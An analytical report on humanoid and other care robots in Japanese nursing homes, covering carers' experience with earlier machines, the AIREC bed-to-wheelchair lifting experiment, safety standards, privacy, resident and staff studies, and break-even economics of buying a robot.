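The anthropologist James Wright came to a much less favourable view by watching carers at work. His *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture that tried three machines: Hug, which lifts a person from a bed or chair; Pepper, a talking robot; and Paro, a robotic seal.

The carers stopped using Hug within days because it was awkward to move from room to room, took longer than lifting by hand, and suited only some of the residents. Pepper was supposed to lead the afternoon exercises so that staff could do other work, but the residents followed it only when a carer stood next to it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. Paro was popular, but one resident became so attached to it that staff had to manage the relationship. Staff also had to charge, clean, move, explain and put away all three robots, which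 on balance added to their work.

Observing three machines in one home cannot tell us about the average, but it can reveal work that a survey would miss, such as a carer standing beside Pepper for half an hour. The manager who fills in the survey may not know about it. Managers seem to view the robots more favourably than carers do. When Eggleston and colleagues questioned more than 700 managers in January 2020, 72.1 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey they cite, 42 percent of workers who had used the robots said they relieved psychological burden. The questions were not identical, but the gap is wide. Eggleston and colleagues also cite reviews of other studies in which robots created new tasks, including fixing faults and helping residents deal with the machines.

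Wright and the economists disagree less than it first appears. The economists' averages are mostly about sensors, which sit under a mattress and need little attention until they go off, while Wright observed a lifting machine and two social robots. Those are the categories with high abandonment rates in the ministry's survey, which suggests that what happened to Hug and Pepper was not peculiar to one home. Wright also found that carers had to look after the robots as well as the residents, a reason for abandonment that is missing from the ministry's tables.

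### From sensors and hoists to humanoids

Sensors give carers information, and most of their benefit comes from saving carers trips. They don't physically handle residents, so they can't drop them. The good results for sensors and the findings on restraints and pressure ulcers therefore don't show whether a humanoid would be safe or useful at the bedside.

Sensors may leave less work for humanoids. Makers suggest using humanoids for night rounds, but more than a third of the services with monitoring equipment already make rounds less often. In those homes, a humanoid would duplicate some of the work of a small device that is always at the bed and already paid for.

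Hoists and other transfer aids are a closer comparison, though an imperfect one. Their main weakness seems to be the time it takes to fetch and prepare them. A humanoid could in principle avoid this by coming when called and lifting the resident without anyone else in the room. But if a carer has to bring it, start it up and stand by in case it fails, it will have the same weakness as Hug at a much higher price. Trials should compare the total time carers spend on each transfer with and without the robot, including the time spent preparing it and putting it away.

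None of the equipment in the surveys does peripheral tasks such as laundry and fetching, so past purchases are little help in judging demand for robots that would. The ministry's data do suggest how much such work there could be. Across all services, managers estimated that full-time staff spend about 70 percent of their time on direct care and 30 percent on everything else. Robots that did a third of this other work would free a tenth of staff time, which is about the size of the gap in the average short-staffed *tokuyo*. That would be worthwhile, but it would take several robots, and part of the 30 percent is record-keeping, for which most residential services have already bought software.

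Past purchases mainly show that managers of Japanese nursing homes are not hostile to technology. A device that fitted the routine spread from 30 to 47 percent of residential services in three years, and homes rarely gave it up. Eight years of subsidies did little to spread transfer aids, which needed a carer's constant attention. Humanoids could follow either pattern, and early sales figures will not show which, since homes bought transfer aids too. A better early sign would be the share of homes still using their humanoid every day a year after the maker's engineer has left.

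## What humanoids can do in a nursing home, and how people respond

The humanoids now in Japanese nursing homes arrived too recently for anyone to know whether staff will still use them in a year. Cinnamon, donut robotics' humanoid, has been in one Charm Care home only since July 2026. So far, humanoids have made the most progress with work that involves little or no physical contact with residents. The table shows their progress as of late 2026.

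| Work | Laboratory or trade fair | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and activities | Small studies | Humanoids and social robots in care homes | Social robots in some homes |
| Fetching and laundry | Folding clothes, at least partly by remote control | Short trials of carrying objects | Carts and delivery robots; no known humanoid |
| Night rounds | Patrol software | One humanoid in a Japanese home | Bed sensors; no known humanoid |
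| Lifting | A 15 kg mannequin without help; people with a carer's help | Chinese care robots, according to press reports | Hoists and other transfer aids; no known humanoid |
| Washing and toileting | Moving one arm or leg, mostly in simulation | Chinese care robots, according to press reports | Bathing machines and toileting aids; no known humanoid |

### Conversation and activities

Among robots, social robots talk to residents most regularly. Fortune (2025) reports that one called Robin was in regular use in 30 American health care facilities five years after its US launch. Robin is 1.2 metres tall, shows a cartoon face on a screen and talks like a seven-year-old girl. The 30 facilities include children's hospital wards as well as nursing homes, so Robin is in fewer than 30 elder care facilities.

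Research on humanoids for older people has also focused on companionship. Cui, Li and colleagues reviewed 59 studies in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (2026). The most common use was social interaction, in 23 studies, followed by memory and thinking exercises in 15 and physical exercise in 11. Only one study was about a robot handing objects to people. Researchers most often used Pepper, which the reviewers count as a humanoid.

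Conversation is safer than lifting, but still difficult in a nursing home. Some robots in the review could not follow speech in noisy rooms. In one study, residents with hearing loss or poor sleep benefited much less from the robot. Someone also had to start and supervise most of the robots.

Even a robot that converses fluently would free little staff time, because much of the conversation in a nursing home happens while a carer is washing or dressing someone. It could help more by keeping a group of residents occupied while staff put others to bed. This doesn't require hands, so a screen or a small social robot might do it as well as a humanoid.

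### Fetching and laundry

Enactic's humanoid, Ena, is meant to clean rooms, do laundry and keep watch at night, and the company plans to begin sales in 2028. Sankei Shimbun's *Humanoid Assistant Robots to Ease the Care Staff Shortage* (2026) describes a test in October at Enactic's Tokyo laboratory, in which a robot arm took clothes out of a laundry net and neatly folded them one by one. An operator can also control the arm from a distance and feel the forces on it. Engineers are training the robot's software on the doors and ramps in care facilities.

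At a trade fair the same month, Seo watched Ena fold a T-shirt under remote control. An Enactic employee also had the robot open a tote bag, put the shirt inside and close the zip. Zips and soft cloth are hard to handle, so this is good evidence of the robot's dexterity, but it shows little about what the robot can do without an operator.

Folding is also only one part of the laundry. Someone has to collect the clothes from the rooms, separate the soiled items, load the washer, move the clothes to the dryer, fold them and return them to the right wardrobe. If a robot succeeded at each of these six steps 95 percent of the time, it would complete all six without a mistake only about 74 percent of the time. Staff could do the hardest steps themselves, but they would have to be available whenever the robot reached one.

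Fetching is closer to being useful, because much of it consists of moving along a corridor. The hard parts are picking the object up and handing it over. ZEALS's D1 delivered objects at a Tokyo care facility but could not pour from a jug. The Charité hospital in Berlin and the research institute Fraunhofer IPA are involved in a project to adapt the Workerbot9, a robot already in production. Müller's *How This Robot Is Meant to Relieve Nurses and Entertain Patients* describes the aim as supporting nursing staff and entertaining patients. The project is still in development and is meant for a hospital rather than a nursing home.

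### Night rounds

Cinnamon can already patrol, according to APOC Wire, and its makers will next work on having it answer nurse calls. When a resident presses the call button and says what they need, the robot would go to the room and help. The companies say the type of AI that controls it, which turns images and language into movements, is still at an early stage everywhere. Hwang reports that in South Korea, SK Intellix and three partners plan to test whether SK Intellix's wellness robot can raise the alarm after a fall and record its own patrols.

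A patrolling robot has to compete with bed sensors. If it spends 30 seconds in each room every hour, it observes each resident for less than 1 percent of the night. Sankei Shimbun reports that room visits halved and falls dropped by a fifth where a sensor with a camera was installed, although there was no comparison group.

A humanoid could be more useful after the alarm goes off, because it could pick up a blanket or bring a glass of water, which a sensor cannot do. But if the resident wants to go to the toilet, a robot that cannot support them has to call a carer, who would have come anyway. The most useful result from the Charm Care trial would therefore be the share of nurse calls that cinnamon handles without a carer coming to the room.

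Meeting an unfamiliar robot at night can also be frightening. Cui and colleagues mention a robot that switched itself on at night, which would be alarming even from a small tabletop model. Cinnamon is about as tall as a man, and a resident with dementia who wakes to find it in the doorway may not know what it is.

### Lifting: the AIREC experiment

A capable robot would relieve carers most by lifting people. Carers in Japan do this about 40 times a day on average, according to ifeng's *A Care Robot Lifts an "Elderly Person" into a Wheelchair on Its Own for the First Time* (2026).

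In November 2026, Miller and colleagues reported that a humanoid had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the movement, which they believe is a first. The robot, AIREC, comes from Japan's state-funded Moonshot programme. It has a head, a torso, two arms with hands, and a wheeled base that can move in any direction. Its software has to control 35 joints and directions of movement at once, including 14 in the arms and 12 in the hands.

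The researchers trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements, scores points for good results and gradually does more of what scored well. They did all the training in simulation, where dropping a patient hurts no one. A single graphics card ran 2,048 simulated bedrooms at once, and the program became competent in about an hour.

Scoring the program only on getting the person closer to the wheelchair did not work. In one set of five training runs, the wheelchair was further away and there was an obstacle between it and the bed. One robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, another flipped the person through a full circle, and only one succeeded. The researchers therefore added three aids to learning.

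The first specifies which parts of the two bodies belong together. The researchers marked eight points on the robot and five on the person, and paired them up. For example, the robot's hands go with the person's left shoulder and left thigh. The program receives the distance between the points in each pair and earns points for shortening it. This encourages the robot to use its arms and chest as well as its hands.

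The second makes the score for moving the person depend on holding them close. If any of the robot's hands or forearms is much more than 30 centimetres from its matching point, the robot scores almost nothing for moving the person, so throwing them no longer scores well.

The third is a rough path for the person's body to follow, up from the bed, across and down into the chair. Without it, the program can often score fastest by pushing straight towards the chair and into whatever is in the way. The program followed the path closely early in training but was free to leave it, and later did when it found something better.

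Together, the aids make up this part of the score:

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{(d-d_0)/k}}\;R_{\text{path}}$$

$R_{\text{reach}}$ rewards bringing the paired points together, and $R_{\text{path}}$ rewards progress along the path. The fraction between them depends on $d$, the largest distance between the points in any chosen pair. It is close to 1 when the robot holds the person tightly, is one half when $d$ equals the limit $d_0$ of 30 centimetres, and falls towards 0 beyond that. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the fraction drops.

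With all three aids, the simulated robot carried the person in much the same way in every training run. It could carry bodies weighing 11 to 33 kilograms and, in most cases, bodies 115 to 180 centimetres tall. When training included random shoves to the person's chest, to imitate spasms, the robot learned to wrap a hand over the shoulder and hold the body closer.

### What happened on the real robot

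The researchers then recorded successful movements from the simulation and replayed them on the real AIREC, in a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and an ordinary wheelchair. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall, weighed 15 kilograms and wore jeans and a jumper. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists and its knees together to keep the limbs under control. AIREC lifted the mannequin, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and let go. It did this with the wheelchair in two different positions.

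A replay is much easier than a real transfer. The robot repeated recorded movements without using its cameras or sense of force to correct them, so the bed, chair and mannequin had to be in the same positions as in the simulation. The replay did not use the ability to adapt to different bodies and sudden movements, which was the most impressive result in simulation.

The replay also ran at a third of the original speed, because the real motors responded differently from the simulated ones. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and the researchers do not give a success rate. The robot often made safety stops while lowering the mannequin into the chair, when several joints came close to their limits, and the team could not solve this problem.

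An expert had also tried controlling AIREC remotely through a puppet-like copy of the robot, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the operator could react. Some companies plan to have a remote worker take over when a robot gets into difficulty. That may work for a stuck zip, but it is a poor plan for a resident who is sliding out of the robot's arms, because the worker may not react in time.

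### How much AIREC can lift

AIREC's motors are too weak to lift most adults. What counts is torque, the turning force at the shoulder, which equals the weight multiplied by its distance from the joint. Miller and colleagues take a person of 50 kilograms and a robot arm of 25 kilograms, both held half a metre from the shoulder:

$$(50 + 25)\ \text{kg} \times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.5\ \text{m} \approx 368\ \text{Nm}$$

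They round this to about 375 newton metres for each shoulder motor. The motors are rated at 220.

That calculation puts the person's whole weight on one arm. If both arms share it equally, each shoulder holds 25 kilograms of person and 25 kilograms of arm:

$$(25 + 25)\ \text{kg} \times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.5\ \text{m} \approx 245\ \text{Nm}$$

This is still about 11 percent over the limit. Working backwards from 220 newton metres gives a maximum body weight of about 40 kilograms, close to the researchers' stated limit of roughly 35 kilograms for the robot.

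The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because part of the arm is closer to the shoulder than half a metre, and the robot can hold the person against its chest. But it also assumes that the person lies still with their weight evenly spread. A resident who twists or grabs the bed rail can put far more load on one arm. The robot would need motors with strength to spare, and stronger motors add weight. Miller and colleagues reasonably call this an engineering problem, since such motors exist.

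### An older robot that lifted people

Japanese robots were lifting people long before AIREC. By 2010, RIBA, a robot from the research institute RIKEN, could carry a person in its arms. Its friendly bear's face was meant to put patients at ease. The robot followed a preset path, and a caregiver adjusted the movement to the person's height and helped with parts of the lift, such as raising the legs.

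Unlike RIBA, AIREC worked without a caregiver's help, but it moved a 15-kilogram mannequin, whereas RIBA moved people. AIREC's software also generated its own lifting method, which could matter a great deal once the robot can use it on people of different shapes.

RIBA's history suggests that a successful demonstration may not lead to a product. RIBA could already lift a person, but the transfer aids that Japanese nursing homes own today are powered suits and free-standing machines. A robot that still needs a caregiver beside it would have the same weakness as the lifting machine Hug.

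### Washing and toileting

A humanoid that could lift people perfectly would still do only part of the job of helping someone use the toilet. Besides the transfer, the carer has to loosen the person's clothing, support them, clean them, notice sore skin and dress them again, often in a small room.

Most reinforcement learning research on this kind of physical care has involved moving one arm or leg in simulation. Other teams use explicit models of the body so that robots can help a person stand up, move an arm or roll onto their side. These methods offer better safety guarantees, but they depend on predicting what the person will do, which is harder with wet skin and loose clothing.

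Ifeng reports that a Shenzhen company has launched humanoid care robots that help with toileting, bathing, feeding, dressing and transfers, and that Chinese nursing homes and community centres are piloting similar products. The report doesn't include success rates or how much staff have to help. In Japan, AIREC's developers hope it will be changing nappies by 2030. Many Japanese nursing homes already use bathing machines every day, but washing and toileting will remain research problems for humanoids until someone publishes results from repeated use with frail people.

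### If robots did only the peripheral tasks

If direct care is years away, the value of humanoids depends on how much other work there is. Sankei Shimbun puts cleaning, laundry, night monitoring and similar tasks at about 30 percent of care work. Managers gave Japan's health ministry the same figure, but theirs included record-keeping, which Ena is not designed to do.

The results of studies that time care work depend heavily on how they define its categories. A hospital study, *Revision of hospital work organization using nurse and healthcare assistant workload indicators*, found that healthcare assistants spent 40.9 percent of their time on indirect care, which included handovers and administration as well as cleaning, catering and linen. In *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2012) sorted 58 activities into eight groups,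 which shows how much detail is lost when work is divided only into direct care and everything else.

*Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes* gives a more detailed breakdown. In the first measurement period at one home, staff recorded 42 cleaning tasks averaging five minutes (about 210 minutes in total), 252 food preparation tasks averaging six (about 1,500 minutes), and 1,394 walks averaging two (about 2,800 minutes). These totals are rough because the averages are rounded, and the study did not cover nights. Staff still spent far more time walking than cleaning, but a robot can save a carer a walk only if the carer had no other reason to go, so it can fetch a towel, but the carer still has to walk to the resident.

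A reasonable guess is that about half of the 30 percent is work a humanoid might do. The share of staff time it frees is then

$$\text{saving} = p \times c \times (1 - h)$$

where $p$ is the share of work that suits the robot, $c$ is how much of it the robot completes, and $h$ is the fraction of the saved time that staff spend helping it. With $p$ at 15 percent, $c$ at 70 percent and $h$ at 20 percent, the saving is 8.4 percent. In a *tokuyo* with 48 care staff, that is about four people's work, while the average short-staffed home is missing five and a half.

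Trials of humanoids should record the time staff spend on the robot, which is easy to forget. In *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots*, observers followed Japanese carers and noted what they were doing minute by minute, with "robot maintenance" as one of the listed activities.

Even a perfect robot for peripheral tasks would leave the 70 percent of work that is direct care. In the same *tokuyo*, that work takes about 34 people, just above the legal minimum of 32 carers and nurses for its 96 places. The residents' need for care, more than the law, would therefore stop such a home from cutting staff much further.

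The remaining work would also be harder. Suppose a carer now spends 70 percent of the day on direct care and lifts people 40 times. If a robot took over everything else and the carer did direct care all day, the number of lifts would rise to about 57. Folding towels gives a carer's back a rest, even though it is a poor use of their training. A home would need to use some of the freed time for breaks, or buy better lifting equipment along with the robot.

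### When a robot falls or stops

Cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall, as RobotToday's *Standards and Regulations* points out. Cinnamon 1 walks on two legs and, according to Donut Robotics, is about 170 centimetres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. If it toppled like a stiff pole of length $L$, its head would hit the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7} \approx 7\ \text{m/s}$$

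or about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot can bend its knees to soften the fall, and someone in a bed or chair would be hit before it reached full speed. Even so, an adult's weight of metal and plastic would land on them. The company's 130-centimetre model would fall almost as fast, but it weighs half as much.

Wheels solve this problem only while the robot isn't carrying anyone. AIREC stops automatically if its balance point leaves a square 12 centimetres wide. That is sensible when it is holding a mannequin, but a resident would be left hanging in the air until someone got them down. Either the robot would have to be able to lower the resident safely after a fault, or a carer would have to stay within reach, which would remove much of the benefit of an unattended lift.

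Another difficulty is that engineers cannot check software that learns its own movements as they would an ordinary program, because a neural network has no list of rules to inspect. Miller and colleagues explain that engineers therefore cannot guarantee that a small change in the situation, such as a slightly different posture, won't cause a dangerous movement. They see certifiable software, touch sensors over the whole body and limits on force as ways to address this.

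Without such guarantees, a maker has to rely on testing. To be 95 percent confident that serious failures happen in fewer than one in $N$ transfers, it needs about $3N$ transfers in a row without a serious failure. For a rate below one in 10,000, that means 30,000 transfers. Ten robots each doing 40 transfers a day would need 75 days. This is quite feasible with mannequins, but they can't show what happens when a person panics during a transfer. The maker would also have to start again after a major software update.

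### Standards and liability

The international standard for care robots dates from 2014 and covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people (ISO, 2014). ISO lists a revised version as a final draft awaiting approval, but the testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The revision covers service robots in homes and businesses and deals with physical contact between robots and people, but excludes medical uses.

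CEN's draft standard *prEN ISO 13482* (2024) may be of little help with lifting residents. According to its German summary, the draft contains no requirements for transporting people with service robots. The final text may differ, and moving someone from bed to chair may not count as transport. But a company that wants to prove its humanoid can carry residents safely should not assume that this standard will be enough.

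IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a broader criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. The revision tells makers to identify hazards and assess risks, but it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Two makers could therefore follow it and still accept very different risks. Supporters of a flexible standard could answer that fixed limits would be premature for machines that change every year.

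Robots that have to balance need their own rules. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) finds that existing standards were written for machines that stay upright. Agility helped write the industrial standard for self-balancing robots, which is still a committee draft, according to ISO. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also concluded that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research was about physical safety, with less on cybersecurity or how people respond.

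Without an agreed standard, liability is harder to settle. If a robot drops a resident, the maker may blame staff for leaving a wheelchair in the wrong place, and the home may blame the software for failing to detect it. AIREC's replay worked only when the furniture was in the right place, which shows how easily that dispute could arise. A standard would at least give a court or an insurer a basis for judging both sides.

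Users of ZEALS's D1 can buy insurance, but the D1 carries trays, so this doesn't show that the risk of lifting residents is under control. Insurance for a humanoid that lifts residents, at a price a nursing home can afford, would be much better evidence, because the insurer would lose money if it were wrong about the risk.

### What the studies find about residents and staff

Many older people like the humanoids they meet, but the studies are too small and short to show whether these people would want to live with one. Of the 59 studies that Cui and colleagues reviewed, 34 had 25 participants or fewer, and only four were randomised trials. Of the 55 that reported how long they ran, 30 lasted a week or less, and four lasted more than 24 weeks.

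Most of the studies in the review took place in real care settings or homes, which is a strength, and 15 were in long-term care facilities. But the search ended in April 2025, so the review mostly covers robots such as Pepper and Nao, a small humanoid used mainly for talking and teaching. Its findings don't show how residents will react to a robot that carries laundry, let alone one that lifts them.

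Within these limits, the results are mildly encouraging. Some studies found less loneliness, better mood and more willingness to exercise. Others found that the benefits faded, or that depression, quality of life and the main symptoms of dementia did not improve over the longer term. These findings are consistent with novelty causing part of the effect, and a one-week study cannot separate novelty from lasting interest.

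Older people's stated preferences differ somewhat from what researchers have tested. They tend to rate reminders and safety monitoring as more useful than purely social functions. They also tend not to want a robot taller than themselves, but a 170-centimetre humanoid would be taller than the many nursing home residents who are small or sit in wheelchairs.

Staff views are more divided. In several studies a robot seemed to reduce carers' workload, but in another it increased their workload because residents needed help using it. Carers complained that robots took extra time and were hard to fit into their routine, and some worried about their jobs. Only 14 of the 59 studies included professional carers, a serious gap because carers would decide each day whether to use the robot.

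Harm was rare, but the review mentions medication errors and people who left a study after reacting badly to the robot. These studies had so few participants that they could easily miss a problem that affected one resident in a hundred.

### Abi in dementia care

A year-long study of Abi, a colourful humanoid companion robot, should show more about what happens after the novelty wears off. UC Davis researchers are studying the robot in the dementia unit of Eskaton Village, a retirement community near Sacramento. They visit every week to observe up to 25 residents and talk to staff and families. Abi chats, plays music and simple games, and recognises people over time. Its maker, Andromeda Robotics, has already placed it in care homes in Australia.

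On its first day, Abi sang "You Are My Sunshine", and residents gradually joined in. A visiting musician might have had the same effect. It will be more important to see how residents respond to Abi months later, on evenings when few staff are around and residents tend to need company most.

The researchers have published no findings yet. They observe daily life without changing it and have no comparison group, so they will not be able to prove that Abi made residents less lonely. Unlike the short studies, this one can show whether residents still approach Abi after six months, whether some come to dislike it, and how much work it makes for staff. Abi does no physical tasks, so the results will apply only to companion robots.

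### Consent and privacy

Residents with dementia may be unable to say what they think of a robot, or may enjoy it in the morning and find it frightening at night. Consent signed by a daughter or son is little evidence of how the resident feels. In September 2026 Tokyo University of Information Sciences announced a study that measures the emotions of people with dementia from their facial expressions while they are with communication robots. This could help researchers learn about people who cannot fill in a questionnaire, but it requires filming their faces.

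Refusing a robot is harder in a nursing home than in a private house. A resident can ask staff to keep it out of the bedroom, but can't easily avoid it in the corridor or dining room. The home therefore needs a way for residents to avoid the robot, and staff need permission to send it away when someone is upset, even if the family has agreed to the robot's use.

Humanoids also collect more information than most care equipment. A bed sensor can report that someone has got up without recording what they look like. Cinnamon can describe in words what its cameras see, which is useful on patrol but could produce a written account of residents in their bedrooms. Some robots, such as Neo, let a remote operator step in, and that person may see the room too. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* reports a call for specific British rules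 on robots that support people at home. Nursing homes need similar rules on who can watch, what the robot stores and when its cameras must be off.

Privacy matters most in the tasks that humanoids cannot yet do. Cui and colleagues found that older people had reservations about robots helping them bathe. But depending on other people has drawbacks too. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, whom a stroke left unable to speak or move his limbs, as calling robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. Some residents may well prefer a machine to a stranger in the bathroom. If a home eventually has a robot that can do this work, it should let each resident choose and keep enough carers for those who say no.

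## Whether a humanoid pays for itself, and who pays

A nursing home may not want to buy a humanoid even if its residents accept it. The robot has to take over enough paid work each year to cover its cost, and the savings have to go to the home rather than to its staff or the state.

### The break-even test

Suppose a robot costs $P$, lasts $L$ years and needs $M$ a year in upkeep. It works $h$ hours a day. In each hour it gets through a fraction $s$ of the work a person would do, counting only the tasks it finishes. It also takes up $v$ hours of somebody's time, because staff have to fetch it, watch it and correct its mistakes. Each hour the robot works therefore saves $s - v$ hours of human work. If an hour of a worker's time costs $w$, the robot pays for itself when

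$$365\,h\,w\,(s - v) \ge \frac{P}{L} + M$$

The left side is the value of the staff time saved in a year, and the right side is one year's share of the robot's price, plus upkeep.

For example, a robot that costs ¥10 million, lasts five years and needs ¥1 million of upkeep a year would cost ¥3 million a year. Suppose it works at half human speed and needs six minutes of a worker's help an hour, and that a worker's time costs ¥1,800 an hour. A nursing home that ran it for 16 hours a day would save 2,336 hours of worker time a year, worth ¥4.2 million, for a net gain of ¥1.2 million. A private home that ran it for three hours a day would save 438 hours, worth ¥0.8 million, for a net loss of ¥2.2 million. The robot would break even at 11.4 hours of use a day.

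The table changes one input of the nursing-home example at a time. The lower wage is Japan's average minimum wage in fiscal 2025, which is closer to what someone hired to do laundry earns.

| Change | Saving a year | Cost a year | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ¥4.2m | ¥3.0m | +¥1.2m |
| Price of ¥20 million | ¥4.2m | ¥5.0m | −¥0.8m |
| Life of three years | ¥4.2m | ¥4.3m | −¥0.1m |
| Upkeep of ¥2 million | ¥4.2m | ¥4.0m | +¥0.2m |
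| 8 hours of work a day | ¥2.1m | ¥3.0m | −¥0.9m |
| Wage of ¥1,121 | ¥2.6m | ¥3.0m | −¥0.4m |
| 30 percent of human speed | ¥2.1m | ¥3.0m | −¥0.9m |
| 18 minutes of help an hour | ¥2.1m | ¥3.0m | −¥0.9m |
| 36 minutes of help an hour | −¥1.1m | ¥3.0m | −¥4.1m |

Most buyers would underestimate the cost of having staff help the robot. Six more minutes of help in each hour cost the home about ¥1.05 million a year, the same yearly cost as adding ¥5.3 million to the robot's price.

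In the last row $v$ is greater than $s$, so the robot uses more staff time than it saves. It would lose money even if it were free, and the loss would grow the longer it ran.

A remote operator changes this calculation only if the operator costs less than a carer. The saving per hour is the carer's wage times $s$, minus the operator's wage times $v$. If an operator steers a half-speed robot the whole time ($s = 0.5$, $v = 1$), the operator must cost less than half as much as the carer for the robot to start recovering its price.

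Lifting is a special case because some transfers take two carers. A robot that lifted as fast as the pair, with one carer standing by, would still save the other carer's time. But transfers take only a few minutes each, so a robot that did nothing else would be idle for much of the day.

### Prices, wages and speed today

Robotics and Automation News puts most commercial humanoids between $20,000 and $120,000, which is ¥3 million to ¥18 million at a round ¥150 to the dollar. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan in 2025, an average of about $109,000 (¥16 million) each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

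Some list prices are far lower. Invest in China's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* lists Astribot's T1, an industrial humanoid, from 89,900 yuan (about 2 million yen). Unitree's two-armed R1-D starts at $4,290, but eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (2026) warns against comparing it directly with full walking models. Morgan Stanley estimates, in Fortune (2026), that Chinese humanoids are on average at least 20 percent cheaper than foreign ones, partly because they contain more local parts.

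The known prices of robots meant for care are higher than these. ZEALS's D1 costs ¥5 million. Wang Yan reports that the head of the AIREC project expects its robot to reach hospitals and care homes around 2030 at ¥10 million or more.

Speed is harder to estimate. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The Walker S2 works in factories. In a nursing home, it would have to respond to residents who move and ask questions, so half of human speed is an optimistic assumption there in the near future.

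If the D1 lasts five years and its annual upkeep is a tenth of its price, it costs ¥1.5 million a year. If it works at half human speed, needs six minutes of help an hour and replaces staff time at Charm Care's figure of ¥1,700 an hour, it breaks even at six hours of work a day. If it replaces only minimum-wage work, it needs just over nine hours. At 30 percent of human speed, with 12 minutes of help an hour, it could not pay for itself even by working 24 hours a day.

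Batteries also limit the hours a robot can work. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to *Humanoid Robots*, from the Chinese car-industry news site Gasgoo. A robot that took as long to recharge as to run could work at most 12 hours a day, which is barely enough for the ¥10 million example. Swapping batteries solves this, but it adds to $v$ if staff have to do it.

### How cheap a robot must be to pay in a private home

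If upkeep is again a tenth of the price and the other inputs are the same as in the first example, a robot that works 16 hours a day pays for itself at any price up to ¥14 million, while one that works three hours a day does so only up to about ¥2.6 million. Between those prices, a humanoid is worth buying for a nursing home but not for a private household. The D1's price is in that range, and so is the average price of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, about $25,000.

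The argument that many residents can share one robot is therefore strongest while humanoids are fairly expensive. Below ¥2.6 million, a humanoid could pay for itself in both nursing homes and private homes. Nursing homes would then lose their clearest economic advantage, though each robot would still save them more than it would save a household. The cheapest models already sell for less than ¥2.6 million, but nobody has shown that they can do housework at half human speed.

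Renting brings private homes closer still to breaking even. *Humanoid Robot Price* (2026), by the robot seller Robozaps, lists 1X's Neo at $499 a month or $20,000 to buy. The rent comes to about ¥0.9 million a year, compared with a saving of ¥0.8 million in the three-hour example. But a household saves that money only if it would otherwise have paid someone ¥1,800 an hour. If a daughter would have provided the care herself, she may highly value getting her evenings back, but the household saves no wages.

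### When saved hours become money

Nursing homes have a similar problem. The robot in the example saves 2,336 hours of work a year, a little more than one full-time job. If carers walk less and spend more time talking to residents, both benefit, but the wage bill stays the same. The home gains financially only if it pays for fewer hours or earns more from the same hours.

The simplest place to look for savings is overtime. Japanese care workers do an average of 6.8 hours a month, according to survey data cited by the health ministry, or about 3,900 hours a year in a home with 48 care staff. The robot could remove up to 60 percent of this, but only if it saved time on the days when people stay late. Folding towels overnight, for example, would not help a carer who stays into the evening to write up records.

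A home can also leave a post empty when someone resigns. The legal minimum of one carer or nurse for every three residents rarely prevents this. On average, a *tokuyo* has one for every 2.0 residents, a *roken* one for every 2.2 and a specified facility one for every 2.6, according to health ministry slides from January 2026. Even older *tokuyo* with shared rooms have one for every 2.2. An average *tokuyo* could lose several staff and stay within the law, but most managers think they have too few already.

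Cutting staff can also cut a home's income. Japan's care insurance pays supplements to homes with more or better-qualified staff, so a home that reduces its staff may lose them. In November 2026 an advisory council to the finance ministry gave this as a likely reason why surveys have found no statistically significant link between care technology and productivity or wages, according to the social welfare newspaper Fukushi Shimbun. The council wants the government to lower these supplements and loosen their conditions. In the longer term, it wants fees to be based on results, such as higher productivity or residents regaining some independence.

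If the government followed this advice, homes could turn saved hours into money more easily, which would strengthen the case for humanoids. But homes could also cut staff without buying a robot that made up for the lost labour. The council says fees should protect the quality of care, which would require checking residents' condition as well as the homes' accounts.

A home may have to reorganise much of its work before saving time also saves money. One *tokuyo* in Mito had put sensors in every bed but was not using them. Managers then moved staff between units, timed the night work repeatedly and stopped changing residents at fixed hours. Reorganising the work around the sensors cut the time night staff spent on toileting from 180 minutes to 90, and eventually allowed the home to abolish a night-duty post.

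### The relaxed staffing ratio

Since fiscal 2024 the government has let some homes that use technology employ 0.9 carers or nurses for every three residents, instead of one. The exception applies to specified facilities, most of them private fee-paying homes, but not to *tokuyo* or *roken*. It lets a home with 60 residents employ 18 carers or nurses instead of 20.

To qualify, a home must use several kinds of technology, including monitoring equipment, and divide tasks sensibly among its staff. It must then test the arrangement for at least three months at the normal ratio and show with data that care has not suffered and staff have less to do.

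By mid-January 2026, only 27 of more than 6,000 homes had registered. Of the specified facilities in the ministry's survey that had not registered, 39.0 percent said that using several technologies was difficult, and 38.2 percent did not want to staff at that level. The second answer makes sense because homes average one worker for every 2.6 residents. At that ratio, a home with 60 residents has 23 workers, which is already above the old minimum, so it gains nothing from a lower one.

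The health ministry has tested the relaxed ratio in 12 homes, three of them run by Charm Care. The homes took some carers off direct care, left them out of the ratio, and had them wait or do other work. These carers could still step in during an emergency, such as when several residents called at once. This was a sensible way to protect residents, but it made the test homes less like a home that has let two people go.

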